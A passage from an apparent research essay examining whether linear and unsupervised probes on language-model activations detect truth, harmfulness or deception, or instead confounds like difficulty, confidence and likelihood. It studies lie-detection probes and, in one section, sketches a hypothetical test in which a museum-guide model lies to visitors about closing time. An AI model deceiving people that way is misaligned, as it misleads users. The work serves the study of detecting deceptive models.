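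They would also keep any confound that all the designs share. Nearly all of these experiments ask people what they saw, and answering takes memory, a decision and a movement. Some researchers therefore infer awareness from an indirect sign instead of a report. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco consider this unnecessary as long as the aware and unaware trials make the same demands on the person who answers. But equal demands do not fix the criterion, which is how willing people are to say "seen". If that willingness rises with awareness in every design, the activity that reflects it will be part of the overlap too.

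## How does the performance-matching argument apply to a language model?

Contrast-pair probes are open to the same objection as comparisons of "seen" with "unseen" trials. Suppose a probe learns from true and false statements and then sorts new ones almost perfectly. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The true and false statements differ in performance as well as in truth. For example, the model is surer of the true ones, or gives them a higher probability.
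2. This difference in performance is present in the activations, in a form that a linear probe can use.
3. Training a probe puts weight on whatever separates the labels.
4. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it detects truth, performance or a mixture of the two.

The conclusion is only that the probe could get the same score by detecting performance, not that it does. The argument applies only if the two sides of the pairs differ in performance, and in some datasets they may not. They clearly differ in Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, because the true ones are much more likely as text. A difference is less obvious in deception pairs where the model's reply is word for word the same. Anyone who can run the model can check for a difference in likelihood by computing the log-probabilities. The claims about activations and about training are more general, and both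 need support.

### Can a linear probe detect difficulty?

The most direct evidence that a language model's activations can encode a problem's difficulty comes from mathematics and programming. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The problems came from Easy2Hard-Bench, which gives each problem a difficulty score. The scores are based on human performance for problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, and from the programming site Codeforces. For GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, they are based on language models' performance. The best rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty (1 would be a perfect ordering, 0 no relation) were 0.88 for the AMC, 0.81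 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. On the AMC, even a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.82.

Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent what people find hard better than what language models find hard. But the problems changed along with the labels, so the gap may have come from the problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided this by predicting both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems. To measure difficulty for the model, they had the Qwen2.5-Math models answer each problem 50 times and GPT-OSS-20B five times, and took the share of correct answers. They also trained predictors that saw only the words of the problem. The rank correlations for two of the models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, were:

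| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for people, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Difficulty for the model, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Difficulty for the model, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

A probe therefore does predict what students found hard better than what the model itself finds hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes it harder to recover from the activations how hard the model finds a question. But the labels themselves may get harder to predict, since the word-based correlation falls by about as much as the activation-based one (0.17 against 0.18). Five attempts give only a coarse success rate, and when the model fails less often, there are fewer differences in that rate to rank.

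Performance confounds depend on how well the model does a task, so difficulty for the model matters most here. A correlation between 0.40 and 0.64 is only moderate, but a probe could still use it. Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes did a simpler task, predicting whether the most common of five answers would be right, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85 in mathematics. Difficulty for people can matter too, because people write most contrast datasets. If the harmful requests in a dataset need more expert knowledge than the harmless ones, a probe could easily exploit that difference.

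The word-based predictors don't affect the argument about confounds, because a probe can use difficulty whether the model computes it or it is plain from the vocabulary. They would, however, be a problem for the claim that models assess difficulty for themselves.

Factual questions give a similar result, with a method closer to that of a truth probe. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a model's mean activations on questions it went on to answer correctly and on questions it went on to get wrong. They used the activation at the question's last token, before there was any answer to be true or false. Across six models, a direction from trivia questions predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on other trivia questions and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. As few as 160 examples gave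 robust results. A probe for whether a model's answers are true could therefore score around 0.8 on such questions without using the answers.

This direction may well track confidence. Questions to which some models replied "I don't know" lay at its low end, further out than questions the models tried to answer and got wrong. On GSM8K the direction did little or no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, so there is probably no single "performance" axis that covers every kind of task.

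Difficulty and confidence also seem to be distinct inside a model. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe on mathematics problems that annotators had graded for difficulty. The probe's average prediction was 2.7 for problems at level 3 and 9.6 for problems at level 9. In their case studies, the tokens that the probe scored as difficult were not those where the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out. If this holds more widely, difficulty could still vary in a dataset matched on confidence.

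The argument doesn't require these studies to show that the model uses difficulty when it answers, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Lee and colleagues did look for attention heads responsible for difficulty, with mixed success. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they intervened on the heads they had picked to make hard problems seem easier, but this lowered an independent probe's difficulty estimates less than the same intervention on random heads.

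### What a probe does with two signals

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use confidence even when truth alone is enough to separate the labels. Their proof covers classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary after long training on separable data. Say the nearest true statement lies at 1 on a truth axis and 0.5 on a confidence axis, and the nearest false one at −1 and −0.5. A boundary that uses truth alone is a distance of 1 from each. A tilted boundary that also uses confidence is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 from each, so training leads to the tilted one, even though the truth-only boundary already has 100% accuracy. Truth and confidence need to be correlated only in the examples nearest the boundary.

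Real activations are noisy, and then confidence improves the accuracy as well. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, truth and confidence, on perpendicular axes, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. In the training pairs, the true statement is higher than the false one by 1 in truth and by 2 in confidence, on average. The difference of means is then

$$\theta = (1,\ 2),$$

which gives confidence twice the weight of truth. Now test the probe on data where true and false statements differ by $\delta_t$ in truth and $\delta_c$ in confidence. Their average scores differ by $\delta_t + 2\delta_c$, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{5}$. Therefore

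$$d' = \frac{\delta_t + 2\delta_c}{\sqrt{5}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because AUROC compares two noisy scores.

On data like the training pairs, $d'$ is 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 and the AUROC is 0.94. If the true and false statements have the same confidence, only the truth gap remains, so $d'$ falls to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and the AUROC to 0.62. If the false statements have higher confidence, the gap is 1 − 4 = −3, $d'$ is −1.34, and the AUROC is 0.17. Training on pairs with matched confidence gives $\theta = (1, 0)$, so $d'$ is 1 regardless of how confidence differs between the true and false statements.

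| Test data | Truth gap | Confidence gap | Probe from ordinary pairs | Probe from matched pairs | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the ordinary training pairs | 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Confidence matched | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Confidence reversed | 1 | −2 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

On ordinary data, the probe that detects only truth has the lowest score. The mixed probe scores 0.94, the highest any linear probe can reach there, so anyone who picks probes by their score on held-out data of the same kind will pick the mixed probe and discard the one they wanted. Testing on matched data shows that the mixed probe relies partly on confidence, but its score of 0.62 understates how much information about truth the activations contain, because the weight on confidence now adds only noise. To measure that information, researchers have to train and test on matched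 data.

A probe with no relation to truth would score 0.5, not 0.17. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe relies on something whose association with the label reversed between the training data and the test data. The activations still contain a truth signal, since the truth gap is 1 in every row of the table. Reversing the probe's output would raise 0.17 to 0.83 but lower 0.94 to 0.06, so it wouldn't solve the problem. When Natarajan and colleagues' default deception probe fell below chance on one dataset, something in its training pairs must have had the opposite association with deception there, but the score alone doesn't identify it.

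A score of exactly 0.5 is harder to interpret, since a probe can score at chance either by detecting nothing or by detecting two signals that cancel. In this example, they cancel when the confidence gap is −0.5, because the truth gap is 1 and the weighted confidence gap is then −1.

### Three conditions for a probe

The requirements that Morales and colleagues set for comparing aware with unaware perception carry over to probes with small changes:

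- Researchers have some reason to think that the performance variable can change while the target property stays the same, so that it needs controlling.
- They measure difficulty, confidence and likelihood in the model they are testing, and show that none of them separates the positive cases from the negative ones. Used as a score by itself, each should have an AUROC near 0.5.
- The target property still differs, according to labels that do not come from the model's performance.

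If a probe scores well above 0.5 on data that meet these conditions, it must be using something other than the matched variables. A study that fails any of the conditions can't separate the target from performance, even if its probe scores high.

For truth, there is good reason to think that the variables can be separated. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same activations, one for the correct option and one for the option the model chose. The first was right more often than the model, so it can't simply have been predicting the model's choice. The second often predicted that choice with over 90% accuracy.

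Published difficulty labels are a poor substitute for measuring difficulty in the model under test, though measuring it takes more work. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 1,500 problems from the results of 32 models. Its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with Codeforces ratings and 0.42 with the difficulty levels of MATH, a standard benchmark. Two sets of problems with the same official level could therefore differ considerably in difficulty for a model.

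Gjølbye and colleagues also show how an unmatched variable can reverse a result. They measured how directly a model's activations travel from the start of a written solution to its end. In reasoning models, harder programming problems seemed to produce less direct paths, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. But harder problems also get longer solutions, and a longer path is less direct for purely geometrical reasons. After correcting for length, they found a correlation of +0.41.

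A matched design for truth could use an atlas to label statements true or false, and include both plain and negated statements. The model usually assigns higher probability to the true statements when they are plain, but often to the false ones when they are negated. Researchers can therefore select statements so that the true and false groups have the same average log-probability and the same number of negations. They can also ask the model for a verdict on each statement and keep only those on which it is equally confident, whether it answers "true" or "false".

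To test a probe for the correctness of a model's own answers, the neatest comparison is between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, because the question's difficulty is identical. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison in a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, log-probabilities and features of the problem predicted correctness about as well as the activations did, with AUROCs of 0.620 and 0.632. Between two answers to the same question, the activations still carried some signal about correctness. This design matches only difficulty, because the two answers can still differ in likelihood and confidence.

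For harmfulness, the two requests in a pair should require the same knowledge to answer. "How do I open the lock on my shed without the key?" and the same question about a neighbour's shed have the same useful answer, so they are equally difficult in that sense. Wang and colleagues paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a bread", which require different knowledge. Even with well-matched requests, researchers would have to compare their log-probabilities and keep only pairs in which the model helps with both requests or refuses both. Otherwise the probe could detect that the model is about to refuse. People outside the experiment would judge which request is harmful.

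A matched test of a deception probe needs a reply that is a lie in one case and honest in the other. Suppose a museum closes at six, and a model acting as its guide has a reason to get visitors out early. The model tells a visitor that the museum closes at five. In one version, a notice in the prompt gives the correct time, so the model is lying. In the other, the notice wrongly says five, so the model is repeating an error in good faith. The motive and the false reply are the same in both versions, but the reply is probably more likely in the honest one, because it repeats the time in the notice. Researchers would have to word the notices so that the reply was equally likely in both versions, and check that the model could recall the closing time in each notice equally well.

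### Is a model easier to test than a person?

A language model is in several ways easier to study than a person. Researchers can give it exactly the same input twice, record every activation, and change one activation while leaving the rest alone. They can also deal with lucky guesses. Comparing only a person's correct trials is useless because the person sees a given faint shape once, in one state of mind, so researchers can't tell whether a particular correct answer was luck. A model can attempt the same problem 50 times, and if it succeeds 45 times, luck is a poor explanation.

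The labels are better too, at least for truth. The only labels for awareness are people's own reports, which also depend on their criterion for reporting it. Whether Paris is in France doesn't depend on what the model reports. Harmfulness is less clear-cut, because raters have to decide what counts as harmful. But the raters are separate from the model and can apply the same standard to both members of a pair.

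Deception loses most of this advantage. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so the label depends on what the model believes, which nobody can look up. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments that seemed to show models monitoring their own activations. In one kind of experiment, the model has to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations, but the paper found that classifiers with access only to the input did equally well. In another, the model has to report when someone has tampered with its activations, and three open models could not reliably distinguish this tampering from a manipulated prompt. The paper draws on research into human self-knowledge, where people often seem to know their own minds but are relying on surface cues.

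The analogy is weakest on what counts as performance. A person in a masking experiment has a task, such as telling squares from diamonds, and researchers can count the correct answers. A model that reads "The city of Paris is in Japan" for a truth probe hasn't been asked to judge anything. Its only task is the one it was trained on, predicting the next token, and the log-probability of the sentence measures how well it does that. Likelihood is therefore the closest equivalent to task performance here. Difficulty and confidence apply only when the model has to give a verdict or an answer. When the model only reads the statement, judging it is what Morales and colleagues call a latent task, one the experiment could have measured but didn't. Matching statements on likelihood doesn't guarantee that the model would perform equally well on that task.

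### Is confidence a confound or part of belief?

Global workspace theorists worry that matching performance removes part of awareness, and a similar worry applies to truth probes. On a common view in philosophy, belief comes in degrees, and believing a statement strongly means giving it a high probability. If a truth probe is meant to detect what the model believes, then matching true and false statements on the probability the model assigns them would remove the difference in belief that the probe should detect.

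A model's degree of belief in a statement is easy to confuse with its confidence in its verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the statement being true, for example when a prompt asks for a verdict. Its degree of belief is $p$, and its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A model with $p = 0.95$ for "Paris is in France" and $p = 0.05$ for "Paris is in Japan" is equally confident about both but believes only the first. Researchers can therefore match true and false statements on confidence while preserving the difference in belief.

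If $p$ itself is matched, even a perfect detector of belief will fail. It would give the same score to a true statement and a false one that both have $p = 0.7$, so its AUROC on a set of such pairs would be 0.5. A detector of truth would separate them, but only if the activations hold information about truth that isn't reflected in the model's verdict. Burns and colleagues hoped to find such information. A probe that succeeds when $p$ is matched is therefore impressive, but one that fails may still be a good detector of belief.

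This causes trouble for probes that judge the model's own answers, because the model's confidence in the answer "Canberra" is nearly the same as its degree of belief that "Canberra" is correct. Matching on confidence therefore also matches on belief. If a probe then fails, the failure shows at least that it can't catch confident errors. That matters a great deal if the probe is meant to catch them, but much less if it is meant to find out what the model thinks.

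False statements that the model believes, such as popular misconceptions, offer a more direct test. A probe should score them high if it measures belief and low if it measures truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues show how closely truth and confidence can be connected inside a model. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which each subject has one correct attribute, so "true" amounts to "frequent in training". When the model processes a true statement, the attribute it predicted and the attribute in the statement partly cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than a false statement does. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length. This enlarges what remains in the shorter vector, including the prediction about the next fact, so the model predicts that fact more confidently after a true statement. Frequency in the training text causes the truth signal here, and the signal in turn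 raises confidence. If researchers matched true and false statements on the confidence that follows them, they would keep only the cases in which the signal hadn't had its usual effect.

The same caution applies to any variable that the target influences. Matching on an effect of the target can hide the target, whereas matching on a plain confound only reduces the amount of usable data. The effect of matching therefore depends on how each performance variable is related to each target. The relationships given below are judgements rather than measurements, and some would change with the dataset.

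| Target | Difficulty | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Confound | Confound if it means certainty either way; part of the target if the probe is for belief and it means degree of belief | Mostly an effect, since people write more true statements than false ones |
| Correctness of the model's answer | Cause | Part of the model's belief in its answer | Closely tied to confidence |
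| Harmfulness of a request | Confound, though refusals can disguise it as an effect | Effect, through refusal | Confound |
| Deception | Possible cause, possible effect | Belief that the statement is false is part of the target; certainty about the wording is a confound | Effect of the instruction or motive |

Harmfulness is the simplest case, because whether a request is harmful depends on what would happen if someone got the answer, not on the model's performance. Refusal complicates the matching, however. A model that always refuses a request has a success rate of zero on it, so the usual measure gives the request maximum difficulty. The model is also likely to assign very high probability to the first words of its refusal. Researchers who matched on either variable after refusal training would mostly be selecting harmful requests that the model had failed to detect. They can avoid this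 by measuring difficulty on a harmless request that needs the same answer, such as the one about the user's own shed.

Performance matching is hardest to apply to deception. A model may deceive because a task is too difficult, for example by inventing a result it couldn't obtain. Lying may also be harder than telling the truth, since the model has to keep the false version consistent. Matching honest and deceptive examples on difficulty would then remove some real deception along with the confound. Matching them on how strongly the model believes what it says would be worse, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same false sentence and differ only in whether the speaker believes it.

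## Do truth probes track how likely or fluent a statement is?

A truth probe could be detecting only likelihood, separating true statements from false ones because the true ones are more probable text. Or its score could depend on both truth and likelihood. A dataset whose false statements are the more likely ones can test the first possibility. A probe that detects only likelihood will rank these statements backwards, so one that ranks them correctly must be using something else. But a probe that relies mostly on truth and partly on likelihood can also rank them correctly, so passing this test doesn't rule out the second possibility.

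A truth probe could use how likely a sentence is, because the model's activations contain that information. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict a sentence's mean log-probability from the activations, and the probe also worked well on kinds of text outside its training data. Adding log-probability as an input to a grammar probe did not consistently improve it, which suggests that the activations already contained whatever part of log-probability was useful.

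### Statements that are true but unlikely

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a probe trained to detect likely text could also tell true statements from false ones. They built a training set of nonfactual text by having LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, then ending each with either the most likely next token or the one ranked 100th. One passage is a programmer's question about Python that breaks off mid-sentence, so it is neither true nor false. The probe trained on these endings was accurate on plain statements about Spanish vocabulary, but it did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where truth and log-probability correlate negatively.

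This shows that a likelihood direction is a poor truth direction, but it doesn't show what a probe trained on truth has learned. The negated statements are more useful for that. "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true, but few people would write it. Truth and log-probability correlate at −.89 across the negated Spanish statements, which is even more negative than the correlation across the negated statements about cities.

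These correlations can be turned into the score that log-probability would get if it were used as a truth probe. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and the log-probabilities in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Then

$$d' = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}},$$

and the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, as before.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log-probability | Approximate AUROC of log-probability alone |
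|---|---|---|
| City is in country | .85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish word means English word | .95 | 1.00 |
| City is not in country | −.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish word does not mean English word | −.89 | below 0.01 |

With a threshold halfway between the two groups, a likelihood detector would label only about 3% of the negated Spanish statements correctly.

Marks and Tegmark's truth probes do far better than that. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, their difference-of-means probe labelled 96% of the negated Spanish statements correctly with Llama-2-13B and 99% with the 70B model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these figures with those of a classifier given only the words of each statement. Trained on the same cities, that classifier got 50% on the negated Spanish statements, so wording alone can't explain the probes' accuracy either.

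This experiment meets the conditions for a valid comparison because Marks and Tegmark measured likelihood, used test data that reverse its relationship with truth, and used labels that don't come from the model. The probe still separates true statements from false ones, so it isn't just detecting likelihood. Other tests support this conclusion. A commenter on the post *How well do truth probes generalise?* recommends the negated datasets for distinguishing truth from likelihood and notes that truth probes often do well on them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made false answers more likely by showing the model wrongly answered examples, and a probe trained on plain and negated facts still had an AUROC of 0.982.

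All these successes depend on the training data. A probe trained only on plain statements could learn to track likelihood instead of truth. Training on negated statements as well makes likelihood much less useful, because true statements tend to be more likely in one set and false ones in the other. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated city statements improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on the negated Spanish statements.

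Their number comparisons show that a probe trained on one kind of statement can fail badly on the opposite kind. The numbers are all between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a statement that begins "Fifty-two is larger than" is almost always false, and one that begins "Fifty-two is smaller than" is almost always true. A classifier trained on the words of the "larger" statements got 0% of the "smaller" ones right. The activation probe for Llama-2-13B, trained on the same statements, got 7%, and the one for the 70B model got 55%. The 13B probe had evidently learned something that reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller", such as which number comes first. That feature may have little to do with likelihood, but it is just as much a confound.

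*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) also used the likely and unlikely passages, this time with Llama-3.1-8B. It trained one likelihood probe on ordinary activations and another on "centroids", vectors that summarise how the model's feed-forward component processes an input. The centroid probe transferred better to datasets of true and false statements, which the paper interprets as a sign that centroids capture the production of a true statement. But where true statements are also more likely, a probe that detects likelihood better will also separate true from false statements better, so only datasets where truth and likelihood conflict can support this interpretation.

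Researchers could estimate how much likelihood contributes to a truth probe's score by training a probe on unlikely truths and likely falsehoods. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets out this design for grammar. One probe is trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and its accuracy on held-out sentences is compared with that of a probe trained on an unrestricted sample. Accuracy should fall to chance or below with the reversed training if the ordinary probe relies on probability, and hardly change if it doesn't. A single test on reversed data can't provide an estimate of likelihood's contribution because it lacks this comparison.

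### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a truth probe can easily fail on negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and applied it to LLaMA-30B. They trained it on plain statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on two subjects it had not seen. The ranges below cover the three layers they tried.

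| Test statements | Plain | Negated | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training included the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other subject. For example, before testing the probe on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on "The earth orbits the sun" and on negated statements about companies. Accuracy was still poor, so they conclude that the probe had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the original datasets. But the extra training was a weak remedy, because it added only 550 negated statements about companies to more than 16,000 plain statements, so about one training example in thirty contained a negation.

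Levinstein and Herrmann did not measure likelihood, and their result has several possible explanations. The probe may have detected likely text, names that often occur together, or true statements without the word "not". They list many more properties it could have detected, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online", and argue that no training set could rule them all out. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is already clear to them, and such statements tend to be commonly believed and easy to check.

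Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failures by proposing that true and false statements differ along two directions. One, $t_G$, points the same way for all statements. The other, $t_P$, reverses when a statement is negated. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

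$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

In plain statements, the difference between true and false lies along $t_G + t_P$, so that is the direction a difference-of-means probe will find. In negated statements, the difference lies along $t_G - t_P$. The gap between the scores that the plain-trained probe gives to true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

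The probe still works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, scores at chance if the two are equally long, and ranks negated statements backwards if $t_P$ is longer. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues used this account to build a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more realistic lies with 95% accuracy.

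The same formula can explain a pattern that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities is opposite for plain and negated statements, as expected if $t_P$ dominates. The two directions are roughly at right angles in the middle layers and line up in later ones. The general truth signal seems to grow relative to the reversing one in later layers, so a probe's reliance on confounds may depend on the layer it reads.

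Likelihood is an obvious candidate for $t_P$ because negation usually reverses its relationship with truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest another, the close association between two names such as "Beijing" and "China". The association is the same in "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", so it too accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. These datasets don't separate likelihood from association. Training on both plain and negated statements cancels either one, so the distinction hardly matters for building a better probe. But a probe's failure on negated statements isn't enough to show that it detects likelihood, since association alone could cause the failure.

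### Finding "knowledge" without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) can learn confounds even though it uses no truth labels. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Their probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible because the labelling is chosen to give the better score. The last-layer probe had learned to detect the word "not", despite normalisation that was supposed to hide it. Its average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones.

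Farquhar and colleagues proved that nothing in the CCS loss prevents this sort of outcome. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let $h$ be 1 or 0. Now imagine a probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version of each question and $1-h$ for the "No" version. Both terms of the loss vanish:

$$\left[h - (1 - (1-h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

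The probe's prediction on each question is then $h$. A feature recording which answer the model assigns a higher probability could serve as $h$ just as well as one recording which answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any CCS probe can be turned into a probe for an arbitrary feature by swapping its two outputs on the questions where its prediction differs from that feature. The swaps leave a symmetric version of the loss unchanged.

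They acknowledge that the proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training will find them. A linear probe can implement $h$ only if the activations encode it in a suitable form. They ran a series of experiments to find out what CCS learns in practice.

In the best known of these, the models read film reviews, and the probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on reviews, and added that "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Farquhar and colleagues followed each review with a sentence giving Alice's opinion, which they chose at random. The two versions in each pair ended with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative". With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS and two other unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Logistic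 regression trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did encode it, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

The experiment can't establish that the probe found what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may only have registered whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. It may also have detected likelihood. If everyone copies Alice, the ending that agrees with her is probably the more likely text, so a likelihood detector would also predict her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues neither measured nor matched likelihood here. They aimed to show that unsupervised methods find whatever is most prominent, and the experiment does show that, whichever explanation is right. The effect also varies between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her opinion several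 times.

A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to classify the topic of a text, and in the examples Alice always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave the answer Alice would have given on new texts about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly still found the correct topic.

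Another experiment added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each film-review prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly. This is surprising because both members of a pair end with the same word, so subtracting one from the other should remove it. The effects of the label and the random word on the activation probably aren't additive. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activation by $s_B$ when "Banana" follows and by a slightly different step, $s_S$, when "Shed" follows. Normalisation removes the average step, $(s_B + s_S)/2$, from every pair. This leaves $(s_B - s_S)/2$ in the Banana pairs and the negative of this in the Shed pairs, so an unsupervised method can cleanly separate the pairs by their random word.

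A later method, Cluster-Norm, addresses this problem by grouping similar pairs and normalising within each group. If the Banana pairs and the Shed pairs form separate groups, each group loses its own average step and the difference between them disappears. The same would happen to Alice's stated opinion if it defined the groups. Likelihood is harder to remove because, within any group, the more likely answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. The correct answer varies in the same way, so normalisation leaves both. Cluster-Norm can therefore remove distractions that divide a dataset into groups, but not a confound that varies with the truth from question to question.

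Schouten and Bloem's 2025 re-analysis of CCS, which traced most of the method's success to the contrast pairs, also proposes replacing the training run with an eigenvalue problem. This has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting values. That would prevent the same data from yielding Alice's answers in one run and the correct topics in the next. Researchers would still have to decide which of the two they should want, and if the pairs differ in likelihood as well as truth, the exact solution will reflect both differences.

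Farquhar and colleagues also found that Chinchilla's probes were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. They argue that a detector of knowledge should not be sensitive to such details, but this seems too strict. The instruction may lead the model to work out the answer more carefully, in which case its activations would contain more information about the truth for the probe to detect. The effect of an inserted opinion is better evidence against a probe than the effect of a change in instructions, because Alice's opinion has nothing to do with the review.

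### Statements that are neither true nor false

Statements about things that don't exist have no natural place on a likelihood scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used such statements to question whether truth is a single direction. Their datasets cover cities, medicines and word definitions, and include true statements, false statements and statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model should be unable to confirm or deny.

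An ordinary probe can only label these statements true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three classifiers, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combined them to give three probabilities. Their method also uses every token instead of only the last. During training, it selects the tokens with the strongest signal from the part of the sentence that determines whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A further step turns the probabilities into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. A set containing both "true" and "neither" indicates uncertainty between them.

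A study of 16 models found that the models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that they encode a third signal distinct from both. Common probing methods did not find a direction that worked reliably across datasets, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

The third signal counts against the idea that truth probes measure only likelihood. If they did, statements with invented names should fall beyond the false ones at the unlikely end of a single scale, and wouldn't need a separate direction. But invented names are almost certainly less likely than real ones and are also unfamiliar as words, so the "neither" classifier may be detecting strange names rather than the model's lack of knowledge. A fairer comparison would use real but obscure towns whose names are as improbable as the invented ones.

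Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a related problem with labels. A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may have no belief about where it is. Labels from a map are right for a probe meant to detect truth, but if the probe is meant to detect what the model believes, some statements labeled false should be in the third group. Moving them there would also reduce the difference in familiarity between true and false statements.

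### What happens when the wording changes

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested truth probes on statements altered to be less likely without changing their meaning. They added typos, scattered punctuation through the text, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the true-or-false label. They measured how unlikely each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token, which is higher for less likely text.

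They trained new probes on each altered dataset, so a low score means the probe couldn't separate true from false even after training on the same kind of text, not that a probe trained on clean text failed to transfer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and it fell as average perplexity rose.

Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as the slope of a line relating AUROC to perplexity. The table gives the slopes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements for a linear probe and for P(True), a method that prompts the model with the question of whether a statement is correct and uses the probability of its answer. The slopes are in standardised units, so they show how steep the decline is but not how many points AUROC fell.

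| Model | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −0.37 |
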